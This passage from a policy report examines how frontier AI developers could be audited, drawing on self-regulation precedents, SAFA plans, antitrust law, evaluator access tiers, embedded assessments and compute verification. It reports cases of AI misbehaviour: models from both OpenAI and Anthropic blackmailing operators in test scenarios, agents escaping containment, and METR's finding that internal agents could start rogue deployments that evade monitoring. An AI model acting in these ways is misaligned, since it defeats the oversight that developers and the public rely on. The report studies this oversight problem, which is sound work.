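The American chemical industry also had reason to fear a shared bad reputation after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian producers had started. The association required every member to adopt the programme's principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety. In the early years, however, companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel members that fell behind.

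In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 facilities, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996, using the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which facilities must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Because large plants normally pollute more than small ones, they estimated the usual emissions for a facility of a given size and type, and measured how far each facility was above or below that figure. They then compared the progress of members and non-members.

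Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. Members improved no faster than non-members after joining, and King and Lenox found some evidence that members improved more slowly. Emissions fell across the industry in these years, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even though the programme had apparently contributed nothing to it.

A firm that joins because it expects trouble might have done even worse outside the programme, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. In a companion study, however, they found that the programme made industrial accidents substantially less likely. Members probably had more reason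 to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

The programme may also have protected reputations better than it protected the environment. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company used to hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. If investors stop blaming the whole industry for one company's accident, the other companies have less reason to police their weakest member.

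The nuclear power and chemical industries had each suffered a disaster, and companies in both feared for their collective reputation. INPO sent inspectors to the plants, gave grades that other chief executives saw, and could count on an insurer and a federal regulator to impose consequences for a bad grade. Responsible Care had none of this in the years that King and Lenox studied. The chemical association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

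### FINRA and the limits of private power

Most AI proposals instead follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that trade securities with the public must generally join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its own employees conduct the examinations, so brokers do not inspect one another as nuclear operators do. Industry representatives sit on its board, but members from outside the industry outnumber them.

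The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most FINRA rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, and a firm that loses before the SEC can go to court. This gives brokers some protection against a private body in which their competitors have a voice.

FINRA has far more formal power than INPO, but it has still missed major frauds. Its examiners inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years while he ran a fraud through an investment advisory business largely outside FINRA's jurisdiction. A similar gap could open in AI if an industry body examined models before release but had no authority over the more capable systems that developers use internally.

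A FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, after finding that it had misused customers' money. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of violating a cease-and-desist order and began a faster proceeding to expel it. Alpine then sued, arguing that the Constitution does not allow a private organisation to wield this much government power.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion, but could continue its proceeding in the meantime. Because the law requires membership, expulsion could put the firm out of business before the SEC had examined the case. The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that such an expulsion requires prior SEC review. The ruling was preliminary and left open whether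 FINRA's structure is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

If federal law required AI developers to pass a private body's test, the ruling suggests that a government agency should be able to review a failure before that failure puts a developer out of business. Delaying the release of a new model would be easier to defend than expelling a working brokerage, because the developer could keep selling its older models during the review. A purely voluntary body would largely avoid this constitutional problem, but it would have no legal power to stop a release.

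### Plans for a standards body in AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that he compared to FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presented it as a watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a federally overseen partnership whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The industry would probably provide most of the funding.

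The body would set benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, wherever it came from. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to build its own and keep them secret, because a company can train a model to do well on a test it knows. Once the process had proved reliable, passing it could become a condition for releasing a frontier model in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

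This is closer to FINRA than to INPO, because the body's own staff would test products with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. An INPO team would spend much of its time examining the organisation, for example by asking how the company handles warnings from its own engineers. Several of the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, before release, so checking only finished models could come too late.

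The idea had wide support among the leading developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman all wanted outside testing and a body that could set standards and certify compliance. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered an agency like FINRA that would report to the SEC. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

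The three companies carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the planned body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

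According to 李's Chinese-language summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, since the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work. Candidates for leading positions included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes, but the group had not yet approached every candidate.

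SAFA does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, and the September reports did not specify what it could do to a company that broke its rules. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he intends to spend more time on policy.

Without government oversight, SAFA would lack what makes FINRA's decisions binding. It would resemble INPO without the NRC, unless the FRONTIER Act or another law gave developers a reason to fear a bad result. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix deficiencies.

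Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry's existing joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members exchange information about threats and publish technical reports, but the Forum does not inspect or grade them. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, test its safety claims by other methods, or supply expertise that it lacks. The report notes that members often differ in their aims and methods, and it presents their practices as examples because no technical standards existed. Anyone grading developers against one another, as INPO grades nuclear plants, would first need a common method.

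### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to peer inspection in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Each company gave the other API access to models it had already released, and relaxed some external safeguards that might have interfered with the tests. Neither company inspected the other's training data, computer security or release decisions.

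Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in long simulated situations, looking for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and behaviour that could undermine human oversight. In many of these tests, the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including some about drug synthesis and terrorist attacks. In artificial scenarios that gave a model a strong reason to blackmail its operator, all the models from both companies did so at least occasionally.

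OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted some jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements. The better result depends on whether wrong or missing answers do more harm, and the two companies had trained their models to balance these risks differently.

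The exercise showed that rivals can find weaknesses in each other's products and publish them without a quarrel. It also put each company's models through tests that the company had not prepared for. But developers tend to design tests for faults they have already found in their own models, and each company knew much better how to get good results from its own models than from its rival's. Anthropic warned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

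The cooperation was also narrow. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service, but said that access for safety tests would continue. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that rivals, including Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. Developers have much more reason to hide unreleased models from competitors than released ones.

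### Would peers be good inspectors of AI companies?

Expertise is the best argument for peer inspection. Very few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them work for a handful of companies. An engineer who has dealt with an agent that escaped its test environment would know which logs to ask for and which explanations to doubt. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that they had had containment failures, so all four have relevant experience. They may also have come to regard such failures as normal, which is the weakness that Fukushima exposed in nuclear peer review.

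The companies' shared exposure to an accident is harder to judge. Suppose that an inspection costs $150 million and lowers the chance of a major accident at one developer by one percentage point. The accident would cost that developer $10 billion and each of its five rivals $4 billion, through new laws and lost public trust. (These numbers are invented.) The developer on its own would gain only $100 million from the inspection on average and would not pay for it. The six companies together would gain

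0.01 × ($10 billion + 5 × $4 billion) = $300 million,

so they should be willing to pay for it jointly. But if customers left the responsible company for its rivals, and each rival gained $1 billion more from them than it lost, the joint benefit would fall to $50 million. The rivals would then have no financial reason to prevent the accident at all.

Nuclear utilities were rarely in this position, because in INPO's early years most of them sold electricity in separate regions, at prices that state regulators approved. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear utilities and have more trade secrets to protect. It also thought that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby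 group, should not run it. The oil industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the lobby group that year.

Peer inspection is also harder with so few AI companies. INPO began with dozens of utilities, so a harsh inspector was unlikely to have staff from the plant he had criticised inspect his own soon afterwards. If SAFA began with three members and used their staff as inspectors, each company would know that a company it criticised would soon be inspecting it. All three might become lenient without discussing it. Expelling a member would remove a large part of the industry from the scheme. Using permanent inspectors, with only a few visiting experts from the companies, would reduce the risk of mutual leniency and keep some of the expertise. The inspectors would still need to be paid by a body that a displeased member could not easily pressure.

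### Antitrust law and newcomers

American antitrust law also limits what rivals may do together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. They would probably look favorably on a joint test for dangerous biological knowledge. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it limits what customers can buy. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause in development.

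Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down because their race had become unsafe.

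Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have filed an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Public support for a slower pace does not by itself prove an agreement, but the suit shows the legal risk of discussing safety and pace in the same meetings.

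Regulators have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

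The government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity explained that companies could usually share technical information about threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware, because this differs from sharing prices, output or business plans. AI companies could probably exchange jailbreaks and incident reports on the same basis. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about capabilities or release dates. Companies can also describe a proposed scheme to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object.

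An inspector on loan from a rival could run into trouble under these rules, because a useful inspection before release would reveal what the new model can do and when it will be released. The body could have its own employees handle this information and show visiting experts only what they need for a particular test. Each developer could also make its own release decisions after receiving the findings. These precautions would reduce the antitrust risk but also weaken the mutual scrutiny that made INPO effective.

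Newcomers have reason to worry even if the inspectors behave well. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules. His concern has a precedent in the boiler industry. In the 1970s, a manufacturer's executive who sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers helped obtain a letter from the society that suggested a competitor's safety device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable to the competitor under antitrust law.

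Hassabis tries to protect start-ups by exempting models below the frontier, but a successful start-up would still have to meet standards written largely by its rivals once its models improved. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers antitrust protection in return for regularly releasing capable models for others to download and modify, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would help smaller companies, but nobody can recall a downloaded model if the evaluation missed something. A seat on the standards body would be a more direct remedy. Hassabis would give open-source representatives places on the board, but SAFA's planners had not settled its membership rules in September, and they did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of assessments.

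## What the auditor is allowed to see inside a developer

An auditor can judge only the evidence it sees, and under nearly every current arrangement the developer chooses that evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments still relied on publicly available information and products. By the end of the year, a few evaluators had desks inside developers' offices, on terms that differed greatly between companies.

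### What each kind of access can settle

Anyone with an account can test a developer's public product. Such a test can show that the product refuses a particular request, or that a particular trick gets past its safeguards. It is poor evidence of what the model could do with the safeguards off, and it comes too late to affect the release. Limits on the number of questions also make rare behaviour easy to miss. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one of every 200 attempts at a task. (The number is invented.) A tester who can run the task 100 times will see nothing unusual with probability

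0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.61.

A tester who can run it 1,000 times will miss the behaviour less than 1 per cent of the time.

Developers can offer much more than this before a release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model. An evaluator with black-box access can send questions and read the answers but cannot see the model's inner workings. The developer can make these tests more informative by switching off its filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. It can also share the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is declining to try.

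Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With these, an evaluator can estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. White-box access covers everything inside the model and includes the right to fine-tune it, so an evaluator could check, for example, whether a little extra training removes the safeguards. White-box tests give the best evidence of what a model can do, but they cannot prove that it lacks an ability.

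An auditor needs training records to verify a developer's claims about how it made its model. The auditor can use them to check whether the training data contained the answers to a safety test, or whether training rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes. The records cover only what the developer chose to log, and an auditor who does not know a log exists will not ask for it.

Interviews and decision documents are the main evidence about the company's conduct. From minutes and approval forms, an auditor can establish who knew about a problem before a release and who approved the release anyway, and an engineer can tell the auditor which records to look for. Neither interviews nor documents can establish how the model will behave in a new situation.

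METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied heavily on documents. The review covers part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR read a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public text, along with a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this access can check whether the company's argument is coherent and whether the public version leaves out anything important, but it has to take many of the company's answers on trust.

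### Access levels and assurance levels

The European code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
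|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 ("the state of the art") | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 ("more innovative") | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

A developer can give evaluators details of its training data, safeguards and own test results. An evaluator who knows what the company has already tested can test what it missed. Evaluators also need time to design tests, fix them when they break and run them again. Some get more than 20 business days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

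Brundage and colleagues grade the audit as a whole, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence to place in its conclusion. They recommend AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At this level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company.

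At AAL-3, auditors assume even less. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and want developers to help test methods that could make them possible.

An evaluator with AL3 access might have excellent evidence about one model but very weak evidence about the company, which could be running a stronger model internally without the evaluator's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. They also want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, since a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days of an audit.

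### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest assessment so far to look beyond individual releases. It assesses whether the AI agents at work inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

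The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how its staff used and supervised AI, and the pace of progress. METR tested the models itself and added evidence from public models, system cards, published research and earlier work inside Anthropic.

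METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on that basis. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made small corrections and additions after their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish at all.

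METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three needed to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the process. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company started and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR promised to flag a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that it had not flagged the removal of some interesting supporting details. It also sometimes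 left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them.

The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one company. A customer would learn little from it about which of the four had the weakest controls. But no single developer could have produced this account of the industry, because none can see the others' unreleased models.

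### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the risks of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

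Anthropic does not show METR customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Its reason for withholding the architecture is that evaluators may also work for other companies and could carry the design to them. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, if the stakes justify it. Architecture can matter for safety. For instance, a model whose design let it do most of its reasoning without writing it out in readable text would be harder to supervise. METR must therefore rely to some extent on Anthropic to recognise when a detail METR cannot see is relevant to a risk.

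METR has its own wall against leaks. Its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic is developing three tiers for its outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic grants, and need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier get more access and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, but evaluators can publicly object to a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it covers. The third tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

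SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. The work with Accenture, which Anthropic pays for directly, is also at an early stage. Starting new partners in the lowest tier gives Anthropic time to learn whether they can keep secrets and do the work, but it also gives evaluators who want more access a reason to please the company. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for moving up a tier and letting someone else decide whether an evaluator has met them.

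### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had tried a short version of embedding during the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards.

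On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. The four agreements that OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Two involve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. METR's agreement is about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

| Assessor | Main task | What OpenAI provides | An important limit |
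|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training and of suspicious behaviour | Needs confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run | Covers one training run |
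| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

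Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the pilot's rule on employees' statements, if an engineer told the team that OpenAI had skipped a safety test, Apollo could not publish this until OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

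Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. The team has six weeks, starting in early December. It can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can also take a disagreement to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

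The restrictions disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

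Mother Jones reported that in October METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and argued that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. METR can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, which is an improvement on sending questions to a finished model.

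*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment of model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. By comparison, OpenAI's pilots concentrate on alignment and, to a lesser extent, monitoring, and the two with announced lengths last six weeks and four months. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

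### Checking a developer against its own rules

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) defines a compliance review as an assessment by an independent outside party of whether a developer is following its safety framework.

Suppose a framework requires a company to test each new model for hacking skill. If the model scores above a set threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards and get written approval from its head of safety before release. A model tester would ask how well the model can hack and how easily a determined user can defeat the safeguards. A compliance reviewer would ask when the company ran the hacking test and whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing the score. The reviewer would also check that the safeguards were working on the release date and that the head of safety had read the results before signing.

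The two can reach opposite verdicts and both be right. A company might forget the signature but release a harmless model, or follow a weak framework perfectly and release a dangerous one. If the framework's wording is vague, such as a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards, the reviewer has to decide what it means or accept the company's interpretation.

Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect security risks, extra costs and possible damage to the company's reputation. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each practical choice, such as who does the review, what information the reviewer considers and how the findings affect development. A developer unwilling to give a reviewer full access could therefore start with a minimalist review.

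Much of the evidence for a compliance review is less useful to a thief than the evidence for a white-box test. Nobody can copy a model from the minutes of a release meeting, for example. But minutes can embarrass executives or help someone suing the company, so a developer may guard them just as closely. Legal privilege, which properly protects a company's requests for legal advice, is a particular difficulty because companies sometimes stretch it by copying a lawyer into ordinary discussions.

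### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if staff feel able to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In its first report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal said OpenAI had parted with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

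The three said the stated reasons were a pretext, and that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

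OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered, but gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They also said that OpenAI remained committed to outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with safety organisations.

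The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI may have facts it cannot properly publish. But an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question does not know those facts either. The employee does know that three colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, and that the two sides disagree about why. Even if the dismissals were fair, they will probably make some staff say less to evaluators.

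California's SB 53 gives these employees limited protection. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would need protection from another source.

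OpenAI's November terms partly address the problem. Employees whom OpenAI has approved to speak to Apollo know that the conversation is allowed. But if an unapproved employee contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, NPR reports. This protects trade secrets, but it also identifies the employee to the company, which people with bad news about their managers are the least likely to accept. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could combine these with a written list of forbidden subjects, such as customer data, and a promise not to punish employees for discussing anything else.

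### The security cost of wider access

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues explain that the next-word probabilities available with grey-box access can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and that knowledge would help criminals if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who examines several companies could accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

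Wider access also takes staff time. Somebody has to set up accounts, prepare documents, explain unfamiliar systems and watch for misuse, and the people who can do this are often security and safety specialists whom the company needs elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a single liaison officer and standard terms would save some time.

They consider a leak unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk with methods from other industries. These include accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms where visitors can study documents but not take them away. Newer tools might let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, though they are still slow and awkward for very large computations. Working on site can also improve security, because six people with company laptops are easier to supervise than a remote team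 that receives files on its own machines. GovAI lists stronger security controls among the advantages of embedding.

Bank examiners have had very wide access and strict secrecy rules for generations. Federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and a government employee who discloses trade secrets learned in this work can go to prison. AI evaluators have no comparable powers, and usually only a contract binds them to secrecy.

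Even the bank examiners' access has not always been enough. In early 2012, dozens of examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked at JPMorgan Chase while its traders in London built up positions that eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the trades out of its regular reports to the regulator, and that the regulator had failed to follow up when the trading unit repeatedly broke its own risk limits. The examiners had the right to see almost anything, but they did not know what to ask for. This is a good argument for letting AI evaluators read internal messages and talk to anyone they like, since people usually learn of problems in those ways.

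A developer bears most of the loss if an evaluator leaks a trade secret, while the public bears much of the harm if an evaluator misses a dangerous model. A developer left to decide for itself will therefore tend to offer less access than the public would choose. It would make sense to match access to the claim being checked. A review of release decisions needs meeting minutes and interviews but rarely the model's architecture. A claim that a model cannot help build a biological weapon may justify white-box tests by a very small team.

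Evaluators can remember what they saw at a developer, whatever the laptop policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and OpenAI includes them in its rules for embedded assessors. Long periods would worsen the shortage of qualified people, because an evaluator who had just studied one developer's training methods might have to wait months before taking a job at another.

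## Measuring how much computing power a developer used

The number and type of chips and the length of a run give only an upper limit on the compute used. To find the actual amount, an auditor also needs to know how much of the chips' capacity the run used. Most of these figures come from the developer, so much of the auditor's job is to compare records that different people keep for different purposes.

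### Chips, power, bills and logs

Purchase orders and invoices show how many chips a developer bought, and an inventory lists their serial numbers and locations. An inspector can visit a data centre and compare a random sample of chips with the inventory, but labels are easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a case in which US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually run.

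An AI developer that wanted to understate its compute would hide working chips instead of displaying fake ones. The auditor should therefore also use the invoices to check where each purchased chip is now.

Electricity bills are a useful check because the power company keeps its own copy. In a hypothetical example, 20,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of the servers and cooling, would use about 60 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. If the bill showed 90 million, the auditor would ask what else was running in the building. However, electricity use is only a rough guide to the work done, because a chip's consumption does not rise in strict proportion to its output.

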